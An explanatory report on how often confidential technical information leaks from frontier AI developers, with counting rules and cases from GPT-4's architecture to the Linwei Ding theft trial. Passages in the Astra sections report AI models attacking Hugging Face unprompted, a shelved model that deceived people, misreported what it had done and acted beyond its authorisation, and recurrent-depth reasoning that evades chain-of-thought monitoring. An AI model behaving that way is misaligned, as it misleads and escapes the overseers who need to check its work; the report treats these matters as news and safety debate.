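# How often confidential technical information leaks from frontier AI developers, and how to judge a leaked claim

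## What AI developers keep secret and what counts as a leak

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They offer their models to the public but keep most details of how they build them confidential. Some of those details still get out, as when an employee talks to a reporter, a departing researcher takes files, a contractor describes a project, or the company itself puts a document where anyone can find it. In the strict sense, a leak occurs when an insider passes non-public information, without authorisation, to someone not entitled to it. An insider is anyone the developer has authorised to have access, whether an employee, a contractor, an outside tester, a partner or an early customer.

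No single figure can describe how often leaks happen, because they differ too much to be counted together. An employee can tell a journalist roughly how large a model is in one sentence, and it may be published the next day. Copying the model itself means moving a very large file, and a rival who received it would have good reason to keep quiet. A count therefore has to specify which secrets it covers, how they got out and who received them. An investor worried about a competitor catching up needs a different count from a reader deciding whether to believe a rumour about an unreleased model.

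### The technical details

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until the predictions are good. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. People in the field describe a model's size by its parameter count, which is the number of weights.

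The architecture is the plan that connects the numbers: how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and whether it processes each token with the whole network or, as in a mixture of experts, with only a few of its many sub-networks. Training data is the text and other material the model learned from, and the confidential part is often the mix and the suppliers. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes training or running a model better or cheaper, and a person can leak it from memory.

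*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 things that a developer could disclose and scores 13 companies on them. Thirty-four concern the resources behind a model, from the type and number of chips to the instructions that the company gave to the people who wrote its training examples. The list also includes the organisation chart, which is a corporate matter. Here, technical secrets are non-public facts about how a model is built or how it performs, which include unpublished test results but not staffing plans.

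### From publication to secrecy

OpenAI used to publish much of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the company's GPT-3 model and gave its parameter count, its layers, its training settings and the share of each dataset in the training mix. It also reported a bug in the filter that should have kept test questions out of the training data, but it identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) could compare GPT-2 with GPT-3 using public figures: 1.5 billion parameters against 175 billion, and 40 gigabytes of text against 570. Other developers put the size in the model's name, as Google did with PaLM 540B.

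Figures of this kind are worth more together than singly. By a common approximation, training compute in arithmetic operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Someone who learns any two of the three quantities can work out the third, so a leak of two numbers is in effect a leak of three. (In a mixture of experts, N is the number of parameters at work on each token, which is smaller than the total.)

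The turning point came in March 2023, when OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report covers exam results and safety work at length but describes how OpenAI built the model in only a few lines. OpenAI said it withheld the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld |
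| Architecture | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with the attention pattern described | "Transformer-style", the standard family; no more |
| Training data | Five sources, with token counts and shares | Public data and licensed data; no more |
| Hardware and compute | Type of chip, a Microsoft cluster, a chart of total compute | Withheld |
| Training method | Batch size, learning rate, 300 billion tokens | Next-token prediction, then tuning on human feedback; no more |

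OpenAI also planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. Because OpenAI authorises such a briefing, it is not a leak. The people briefed become insiders, and a leak occurs only if one of them passes the details on.

Outsiders began guessing immediately. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates that GPT-4 had on the order of 17 trillion parameters. The estimate is based on a chart in OpenAI's report and published scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. The chart showed GPT-4's error on computer code, which the paper assumes is comparable to its error on ordinary language. Some people claimed to have figures from inside OpenAI, but this estimate was inferred from public material, so it would not be a leak even if it were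 exactly right.

Other developers now withhold much the same things. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the subjects that companies disclose least about, and the average score in their index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies between editions. Some disclosure has clearly stopped, though. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, for example,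 disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Meta is a partial exception because it has released the weights of many of its models. Anyone who downloads them can count the parameters and examine the architecture, so those facts can leak only before the release. The weights don't reveal what data a model was trained on, so that can still leak afterwards. Of the six companies the index has covered since 2023, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

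As developers keep more information secret, more disclosures count as leaks. An employee who mentioned GPT-3's size in late 2020 leaked nothing because it had already been published, but mentioning GPT-4's size in late 2023 would have been a leak. A rise in leaks since 2023 could therefore come from developers keeping more secrets, even if insiders are as discreet as before.

Stanford HAI's charts, which use data from the research group Epoch AI, plot a training-set size and a training time for GPT-4, although OpenAI's report gave neither. Epoch AI estimates many of the figures that developers do not report, so a value's appearance on a reputable chart does not prove that the developer disclosed it or that anyone leaked it.

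### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has published the most detailed account of algorithmic insights as something to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition covers methods used in the main training run, in later tuning, and in making the finished model run faster or answer better. It excludes the model's weights, raw datasets and anything already widely known.

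Model weights are files, so a company can keep them on a small number of guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops. Insights are harder to contain because they exist in several places. The recipe for a training run exists as code on developers' machines, in internal documentation and in the memories of the people who worked it out, so guarding the code doesn't prevent someone from revealing the recipe in conversation. Many insights also have to circulate inside the company, because engineers cannot apply a method they have not heard of. Some insights are also very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an enormously valuable idea that could leak through an overheard phone call.

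Some technical information is harder to leak because nobody could memorise it. A training pipeline, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Other insights reach rivals without a leak because outsiders can see them in the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before answering, its rivals know that the approach works.

Someone who receives stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen method improves every later model the recipient trains, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. The same disclosure can therefore be very useful to a large competitor and almost useless to a hobbyist, which is one reason to record who received it.

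The RAND work draws on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, most of them from security. They rated how feasible various attacks would be and were most concerned about human sources, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. Their feasibility ratings don't measure how often such conversations happen, but they do give a reason for caution about the known cases, because a chat over dinner doesn't leave the trace in a company's logs that a large file transfer may. A short list of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that methods are safe than that weights are. RAND's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

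### Five routes out

Confidential technical information leaves a developer by five routes that are worth keeping apart.

- Disclosure to reporters or analysts: an employee describes a model, or hands over a document about it, to someone who will publish or sell the information.
- Files taken or passed on: an employee copies code, documents or weights and keeps them, or gives them to a new employer, a foreign state or anyone else without a right to them.
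- Accidental exposure: the developer makes non-public information reachable by mistake, for instance through a wrong setting on a web page. Nobody intends to disclose anything, so this is not a leak in the strict sense.
- Access through contractors and testers: the information gets out through people or firms that work with the developer without being on its staff.
- Protected disclosure: someone reports wrongdoing or danger in a way for which the law forbids retaliation. The report may contain technical secrets, but to add it to a total of leaks would be to treat a lawful act as misconduct.

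Some events fit two descriptions but are counted only once. When a contractor talks to a newspaper, the event is listed under the contractor route, with the newspaper as the recipient.

Information counts as leaked when it gets out through an insider's use of their own access. An employee who accepts a bribe to copy a file has leaked it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise treat an insider with legitimate access as acting without authorisation when he transfers an insight to an unauthorised party. If a stranger steals the employee's password and copies the same file, that is a hack, not an insider leak. It is also not a leak when a competitor works out something about a model's design by studying its answers through the ordinary public service.

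A researcher who changes jobs and uses a secret method from memory at the new company has passed on non-public information, which is a leak under the definition. Counts of leaks will hardly ever include such cases, because there is no file or article to find and often no clear line between the secret and the researcher's general skill.

### Counting rules

Each disclosure by a source counts as one leak. If one employee tells one reporter about a model and twenty outlets repeat the story, that is still one leak. If a second employee independently tells another reporter the same thing, that counts as a second leak, though outsiders can rarely be sure that the two sources are different people.

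Leaks of technical secrets should be counted separately from other leaks. Business plans, launch dates, salaries, boardroom disputes and staff messages also reach the press, and a total that includes them is a poor measure of how well a company protects its methods.

A count of leaks should also separate information that became public from information that reached a rival privately. Rivals can use a published secret too, but everyone can see that it is out. Private transfers come to light mainly through investigations and lawsuits, so the number known depends heavily on who looked for them.

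An alleged leak is established when the developer confirms it, a court finds that it happened, or the person responsible admits it. A lawsuit or dismissal shows only that the employer believes a leak happened, and the record should include any denial by the accused. Even when a leak is established, the leaked claim may be false, because an insider who spoke to a reporter may have got a figure wrong.

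In an invented example, a reporter citing an unnamed engineer at the developer Larkmoor writes in March that the company's next model has 900 billion parameters and that its launch has been delayed until June. Eleven other outlets repeat the story. In April a stranger finds a page of Larkmoor's unpublished test results publicly accessible on the web, and the company admits the mistake. In May Larkmoor sues a former employee, alleging that he took training code to a competitor, which he denies.

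These are three events, regardless of how many articles covered them. The March story is an alleged disclosure to a reporter that reached the public. Its parameter count is technical information, and its launch date is a business plan. The April page is a confirmed accidental exposure that the public could reach, though it is unknown whether a rival read it. The May lawsuit concerns files allegedly taken to a rival. In those three months, there were no demonstrated cases of insiders passing Larkmoor's technical secrets to a competitor, but there were three cases in which its technical information may have got out by some route.

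## Technical details that reached reporters and analysts

Leaks to reporters and analysts are the easiest to find, because the people who receive them publish them. The best-known technical cases from 2023 to 2026 concern OpenAI and Google. Some revealed one or two figures about a model customers were already using, while others described work the company had not yet released.

### GPT-4's design, June and July 2023

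OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size or design. An outline of the design may already have been public. On 24 January 2023, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers chips and AI for paying subscribers, published an article on why enlarging the usual type of language model was becoming too expensive. Patel and Wong (2023) later wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that this article had revealed in broad terms what OpenAI was doing.

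In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each in a mixture of experts, for a total of 1.76 trillion. He also speculated that GPT-4 produced each answer in 16 rounds, improving it each time. Hotz did not work at OpenAI, so if the figures were genuine, someone else had passed them on. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) covered the claim on 28 June, when OpenAI had still made no statement.

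A reply to Hotz is more informative about leak rates than the figures themselves. On 20 June Soumith Chintala, who then worked at Meta and had co-founded PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". He guessed that people passed such information around but that "no one wants to say it out loud". If he was right, GPT-4's design had circulated privately and reached at least one employee of a competitor before anyone published it. No count of leaks would include those private disclosures.

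SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account on 10 July. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered it "from many sources", which they did not identify. They put the figures behind a paywall, but within a day someone had copied the main points to Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, and The Decoder summarised them. Most people who can quote the figures therefore know them second-hand.

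The best-known figure is the model's total size, about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. Each token passes through 120 layers in order, compared with 96 in GPT-3. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. On this account, GPT-4 had 16 alternative versions, or experts, of the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, and used two of them for each token. Each expert held about 111 billion parameters, so the 16 together held about 1.78 trillion, nearly the whole model. The two experts used for a token held about 222 billion, or about an eighth of the model.

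Patel and Wong explained why a company would accept this complication. A dense model has to read every parameter from memory to write each token. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would read two terabytes per token. They put the pace of the fastest human readers at 33 tokens a second, and to match it the model would have to read about 67 terabytes a second. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not do this. Yet GPT-4 wrote at reading speed on older chips, and OpenAI charged only six cents per thousand tokens. Patel and Wong concluded that most of the model must be idle at any moment.

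The last main figure is about 13 trillion training tokens of text and code, some 43 times GPT-3's 300 billion. Together with the number of parameters at work on each token, it gives an estimate of the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × (222 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

This estimate is about 55 times the figure for GPT-3, and slightly too low because it leaves out the parts of the model that all tokens share. Someone who knew the model's total size, but not that it used only two of its 16 experts for each token, would have put 1.8 trillion into the formula and got an answer eight times as large. The detail about the experts was therefore as useful as the total size to a competitor trying to work out what OpenAI had spent.

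Besides architecture, the account estimated that GPT-4 cost around $63 million to train and three times as much to run as the largest GPT-3 model. It described clusters of 128 chips, arranged in 16 groups of eight. The layers were spread across the groups, and the eight chips in each group shared the work of each layer. According to the account, OpenAI also added a component for images and trained it on about 2 trillion more tokens. The summary in The Decoder named two large public collections of web text as training data. It also listed Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and a large collection of textbooks, but called these speculation.

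The case is hard to classify because analysts combine what people tell them with what they can calculate, and readers of the SemiAnalysis report could not tell which figures came from an insider. The argument about memory, for instance, depends mostly on GPT-4's observable speed and price. Hotz and SemiAnalysis agreed closely on the model's total size but disagreed on the number of experts. They may have heard different versions of one disclosure or had separate sources, so the episode could involve one leak or many.

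Patel and Wong also disputed OpenAI's stated reasons for secrecy, which were competition and safety. They argued that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to have models at least as capable soon. If they were right, the leaked design would have saved those companies some time but given them nothing they couldn't have found themselves. Hotz's figures came out 14 weeks after the release, and the SemiAnalysis report came out 17 weeks after it, nearly a year after training ended.

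### Astra's "recurrent depth", September 2026

The next major case came on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the article relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique called recurrent depth. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

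A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, can do more work before it writes each token by sending its internal results back through some of the same layers. An ordinary language model sends each token through its layers once and then writes the next token. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the ordinary model writes an intermediate result in words and continues from it. Developers can read this written work, called the chain of thought, to see what the model is doing.

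Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer model. Normally the data go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If layer 3 passes its output back to layer 2, so that the pair runs three times, the path becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model then does eight layers' worth of processing with the weights of four. Repeating a layer improves a model less than adding a new one, because a new layer can store new knowledge, but repetition needs no extra weights. A developer can therefore get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

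The technique was already public. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the day after the report, points out that researchers had published work on looped transformers since 2023. The Information likened OpenAI's version to one that Geiping and colleagues had described in a 2025 paper. The leak revealed that OpenAI had found the idea worth using in its most important model. The GPT-4 case was similar, since the mixture of experts was nearly 30 years old and Google had already used it in a large language model. Both leaks gave rivals evidence that a leading developer had adopted a published method.

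The Information may also have disclosed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article based on TechCrunch's coverage, attributes that report to The Information. The Information also ran a column headlined *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*. Learning that a rival has discussed a method is much less useful than learning that it has built a model with it, but both are facts about unpublished research.

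Safety researchers reacted strongly because they rely on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and a model that can work out more between one written token and the next needs to put less of its reasoning in words. Researchers call reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers, where people cannot read it, "neuralese". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

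The experts were alarmed partly because several of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network think tank said that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Several experts in the article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

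OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on X within a day. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". On that measure, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, as older models do. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that he considered the method fragile and getting weaker for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He promised to write more.

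The statement did not identify an error in The Information's report. Hashim noted that Pachocki never denied the use of recurrence and that OpenAI, when asked for more detail, referred him back to the same post. The Information had already reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) links the complaint about confused reporting to a stronger claim, that OpenAI had deliberately reduced what people could see of the model's outputs to improve its capabilities. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this claim as of 5 September.

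Greenblatt replied that Pachocki's figure was consistent with a model whose number of loops OpenAI could easily increase later, and he asked whether the design made much greater depth a natural next step. He also acknowledged that the reporting might be inaccurate. *The Specter Of Neuralese* sets out the opposing argument, implied by Pachocki's reply, that developers had been adding layers for years without protest and that a loop which only doubles a model's depth is no more dangerous than twice as many layers.

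Pachocki's reply also gave outsiders new information, but they need the earlier leak to turn "within a factor of two" into a number, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Anyone who accepts the 120 layers from the SemiAnalysis report can put Astra's effective depth at 240 layers or fewer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also guesses, from Pachocki's statement, that Astra runs its loop three or four times.

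OpenAI did not comment on the GPT-4 figures, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues responded publicly to the Astra report almost at once. The subject probably explains the difference. The parameter count was not embarrassing, whereas recurrent depth seemed to conflict with a position Pachocki had taken publicly. In July 2025 he was one of around forty researchers who asked developers, in a jointly signed paper, to test and report how well people could monitor their models' reasoning.

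### Google's figures, Q* and a cancelled release

Google announced PaLM 2, the language model behind many of its products at the time, on 10 May 2023. It said the model was smaller than the original PaLM but did not disclose its size. Six days later CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for PaLM. The PaLM 2 figures imply training compute of about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times that of PaLM. This is the simplest of these cases because the documents came from inside the company, the content was purely technical, and the public and Google's rivals learned it at the same time.

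Earlier that month, on 4 May, SemiAnalysis had published a memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". An anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server. The memo argued that volunteers working with openly available models were catching up with Google, largely because cheap methods now let them adapt a model on ordinary hardware. Its evidence was mostly public, so it contained few technical secrets. The confidential part was an employee's judgement of how Google compared with its competitors. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an interview that July that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

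The reports about Q* (pronounced "Q-star") appeared after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. On 22 November, as he was returning to the job, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. Its unnamed sources connected the letter with a project called Q*, which they said could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Some people at OpenAI reportedly saw it as a route to much more general reasoning. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the results.

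OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters but sent staff a message about the coming stories. By one account, the message acknowledged both the project and the letter; a spokesperson said it did not comment on whether the stories were accurate. A week later Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak". The disclosure concerned research that no product used at the time. It included a name and a rough level of performance but no description of the method, so a competitor would have learned that OpenAI was making progress on mathematical reasoning but very little about how.

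In the most recent case, which may not have been a leak, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Journal found that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

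OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, discussed the test results with the Journal on the record the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the story to other media within hours. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. The published articles don't establish whether the story began with a leak. An employee may have tipped off the Journal first, with OpenAI commenting once the story was certain to run. OpenAI may equally have arranged the story itself, which would not be a leak.

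These are prominent cases, not a complete count. None of them centres on a model from Anthropic, Meta or xAI, but those companies may still have had technical leaks to the press. Speculation is also easy to mistake for disclosure. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, for example, one reader recalled talk in April and May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model also used a looped transformer. The comment cites no source inside Anthropic, so it can't be counted as a leak.

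### Leaks about business and staff

Anthropic appears more often in leaks about the company than in leaks about its models. In June 2026 the New York Times published internal messages from Anthropic's staff. By early October the company's IPO prospectus had leaked, according to *AI #188*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi. Later that month, *AI #191* described the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *AI #192* notes that the Journal also covered OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

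One reason to count such leaks separately is that different people hold the information. A company preparing to sell shares has to show its prospectus to bankers and lawyers, who don't need to know about model architecture. Anthropic had given the draft bill to people in Congress, whom it could hardly supervise the way it supervises its own engineers. A company could therefore be careless with such documents and still guard its training code well.

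Neither the prospectus nor the draft bill would help a competitor train a better model, so the harm from leaking them is different too. A prospectus is meant to be published eventually, and Anthropic filed its own within weeks of the reported leak, so it mainly lost control over timing. It also lost some goodwill over the draft bill, because critics objected to the content and found the company's first explanations unconvincing.

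Leaks often combine technical details with news about corporate affairs. The Q* story combined a research result with a boardroom dispute, the "no moat" memo was a strategic argument based on technical observations, and the report on GPT-6.1 Astra covered both a cancelled launch and the test results behind it. A count of technical leaks that excluded every article about corporate affairs would miss half of the cases from these years that an outsider is most likely to remember.

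| Type of secret | Date | What came out | Through whom | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 24 January 2023 | GPT-4's design in outline | SemiAnalysis | 7 weeks before release |
| Architecture and size | June 2023 | GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters | George Hotz, source unknown | About 14 weeks after release |
| Architecture, size, data and cost | 10 July 2023 | GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts and 13 trillion tokens | SemiAnalysis, citing many sources | 17 weeks after release |
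| Architecture | 1 September 2026 | Recurrent depth in Astra | The Information, from an anonymous source | 2 days before release |
| Size and training data | 16 May 2023 | PaLM 2 with 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens | CNBC, from internal documents | 6 days after announcement |
| Research result | 22 November 2023 | Q* and its performance on school mathematics | Reuters, from unnamed sources | No model released |
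| Test results (possibly authorised) | 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in safety tests | Wall Street Journal, with OpenAI's head of safety systems on the record | Before a planned October release |
| Strategy, with technical judgements | 4 May 2023 | Google's "no moat" memo | SemiAnalysis, from a copy on Discord | Not tied to a release |
| Staff matters | June 2026 | Anthropic's internal messages | New York Times | Not tied to a release |
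| Finance | By early October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | Unknown | Weeks before the official filing |
| Policy | October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Unknown | While Anthropic was circulating it in Congress |

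## Files and model weights taken or passed on

When an insider takes files, the alleged recipient is usually a rival, not the public. These cases become known when the employer sues, prosecutors bring charges, or the files appear online. To sue, a company has to notice the copying and be willing to describe it in public court papers. The record therefore leaves out copying that nobody noticed or that the two companies settled privately.

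The number of lawsuits also depends on how readily companies sue, so more lawsuits between AI developers would not by themselves prove that more engineers were taking files. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, plaintiffs across all industries filed 1,552 trade secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024. In California, where most of the frontier developers have their offices, employers can't legally forbid engineers to join a competitor, so trade secret law is one of the few tools they have left.

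### xAI's claims against two engineers and OpenAI

xAI says eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI sued Li and, in a separate case, OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI had organised the departures to get xAI's secrets, or had at least benefited from the departures.

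The 2026 rulings concern only OpenAI's conduct and include no finding that either engineer, Li or Fraiture, copied anything. The caption of OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) lists three OpenAI companies as the defendants, so neither engineer was a party who could answer the accusations in that case. A judge considering a motion to dismiss also assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

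Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had alleged that several employees left at about the same time, communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded xAI material while negotiating their new jobs. According to an analysis on Mondaq, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the material, put it into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing it over. Lin left open claims against the employees themselves. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her remark that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of" them.

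xAI's earlier success in its suit against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. xAI had obtained a temporary order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used any of that information through him.

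xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI should have investigated before it sued. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. xAI's next complaint narrowed the case to one event: Li had allegedly revealed how xAI tuned its Grok 4 model after the main training run, including its reinforcement learning methods, in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without permission to amend.

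### Possessing, receiving and using a secret

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law on the subject. A company breaks it by acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret through improper means. Merely possessing one is not enough. In some American states an employer can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he knows. California's courts reject that argument because it would in effect forbid people to change jobs. An engineer who keeps a confidential file on a laptop may have broken his contract, and may be liable for how he got it, but the file's presence doesn't make his new employer liable.

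The central issue in the June ruling was whether merely receiving a secret breaks the law. xAI alleged only that OpenAI's staff heard and saw what Li presented. Lin held that this was at most acquisition, which is unlawful only when the company actively tries to obtain the secret. Otherwise, an employer could become liable because a candidate said too much in an interview. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she also distinguished asking a recruit to talk about past work from encouraging theft.

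Lin also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI argued that Li had shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential". But OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment process private. Even if they understood that the material belonged to xAI, they might have thought it sensitive without realising it was a trade secret. xAI offered no facts that ruled out these innocent explanations.

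It is very hard to tell from outside whether the recipient of an AI secret has used it. If a competitor suddenly starts calling a company's customers, the company can suspect that someone took the customer list, but a training method leaves no such trace in the finished product. The February analysis on Mondaq suggests that plaintiffs look for unexpected jumps in capability, suspiciously similar features or revealing patent filings. None of these is conclusive, since a rival may have had the same idea. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court never reached the question of how xAI could prove use.

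The court could dismiss the case without deciding whether Li revealed xAI's methods in his interview presentation, so the leak remains an allegation. If he did reveal them, he passed on technical secrets without authorisation, and the presentation counts as a leak even though OpenAI broke no law by listening.

Suing on thin evidence can also be expensive. On 13 July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to point out the lack of evidence and ask for any factual basis. It said xAI had sued instead of engaging. If courts grant such requests, companies that suspect a leak but can't prove it will have more reason to stay silent.

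### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Much more is known about Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because his criminal trial made company logs and private messages public. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office that prosecuted him, lists what the jury found he had stolen: information about Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. These secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train and run large models, and did not include any model's weights.

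Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes on his work laptop, then uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and continued until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. Other reports of the same theft give figures of more than 500 files or more than 1,000, partly because prosecutors expanded the case between their first indictment in 2024 and a new one in 2025.

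While he was uploading the files, Ding was looking for work in China. A Beijing startup called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and pitched it to investors, claiming he could replicate Google's supercomputer and adapt the design. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he saved the files to his own computer.

According to The Wire China, which followed the trial, Google's security staff noticed earlier that month that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about Google employees. They suspected that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case without knowing about the other uploads.

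Google learned the rest at the end of December, when someone outside the company told it that Ding had presented his startup at an investors' event in Beijing. It suspended his access within about an hour and soon found the uploads in its logs, more than 19 months after the first one. Testimony at trial indicated that Google's monitoring software had not flagged the copying, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. The software recorded some six million uploads and downloads a day, and a member of the security team said that Ding's copies lacked contextual details the software needed to flag them. Google also failed to notice that Ding's laptop was in China while an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office.

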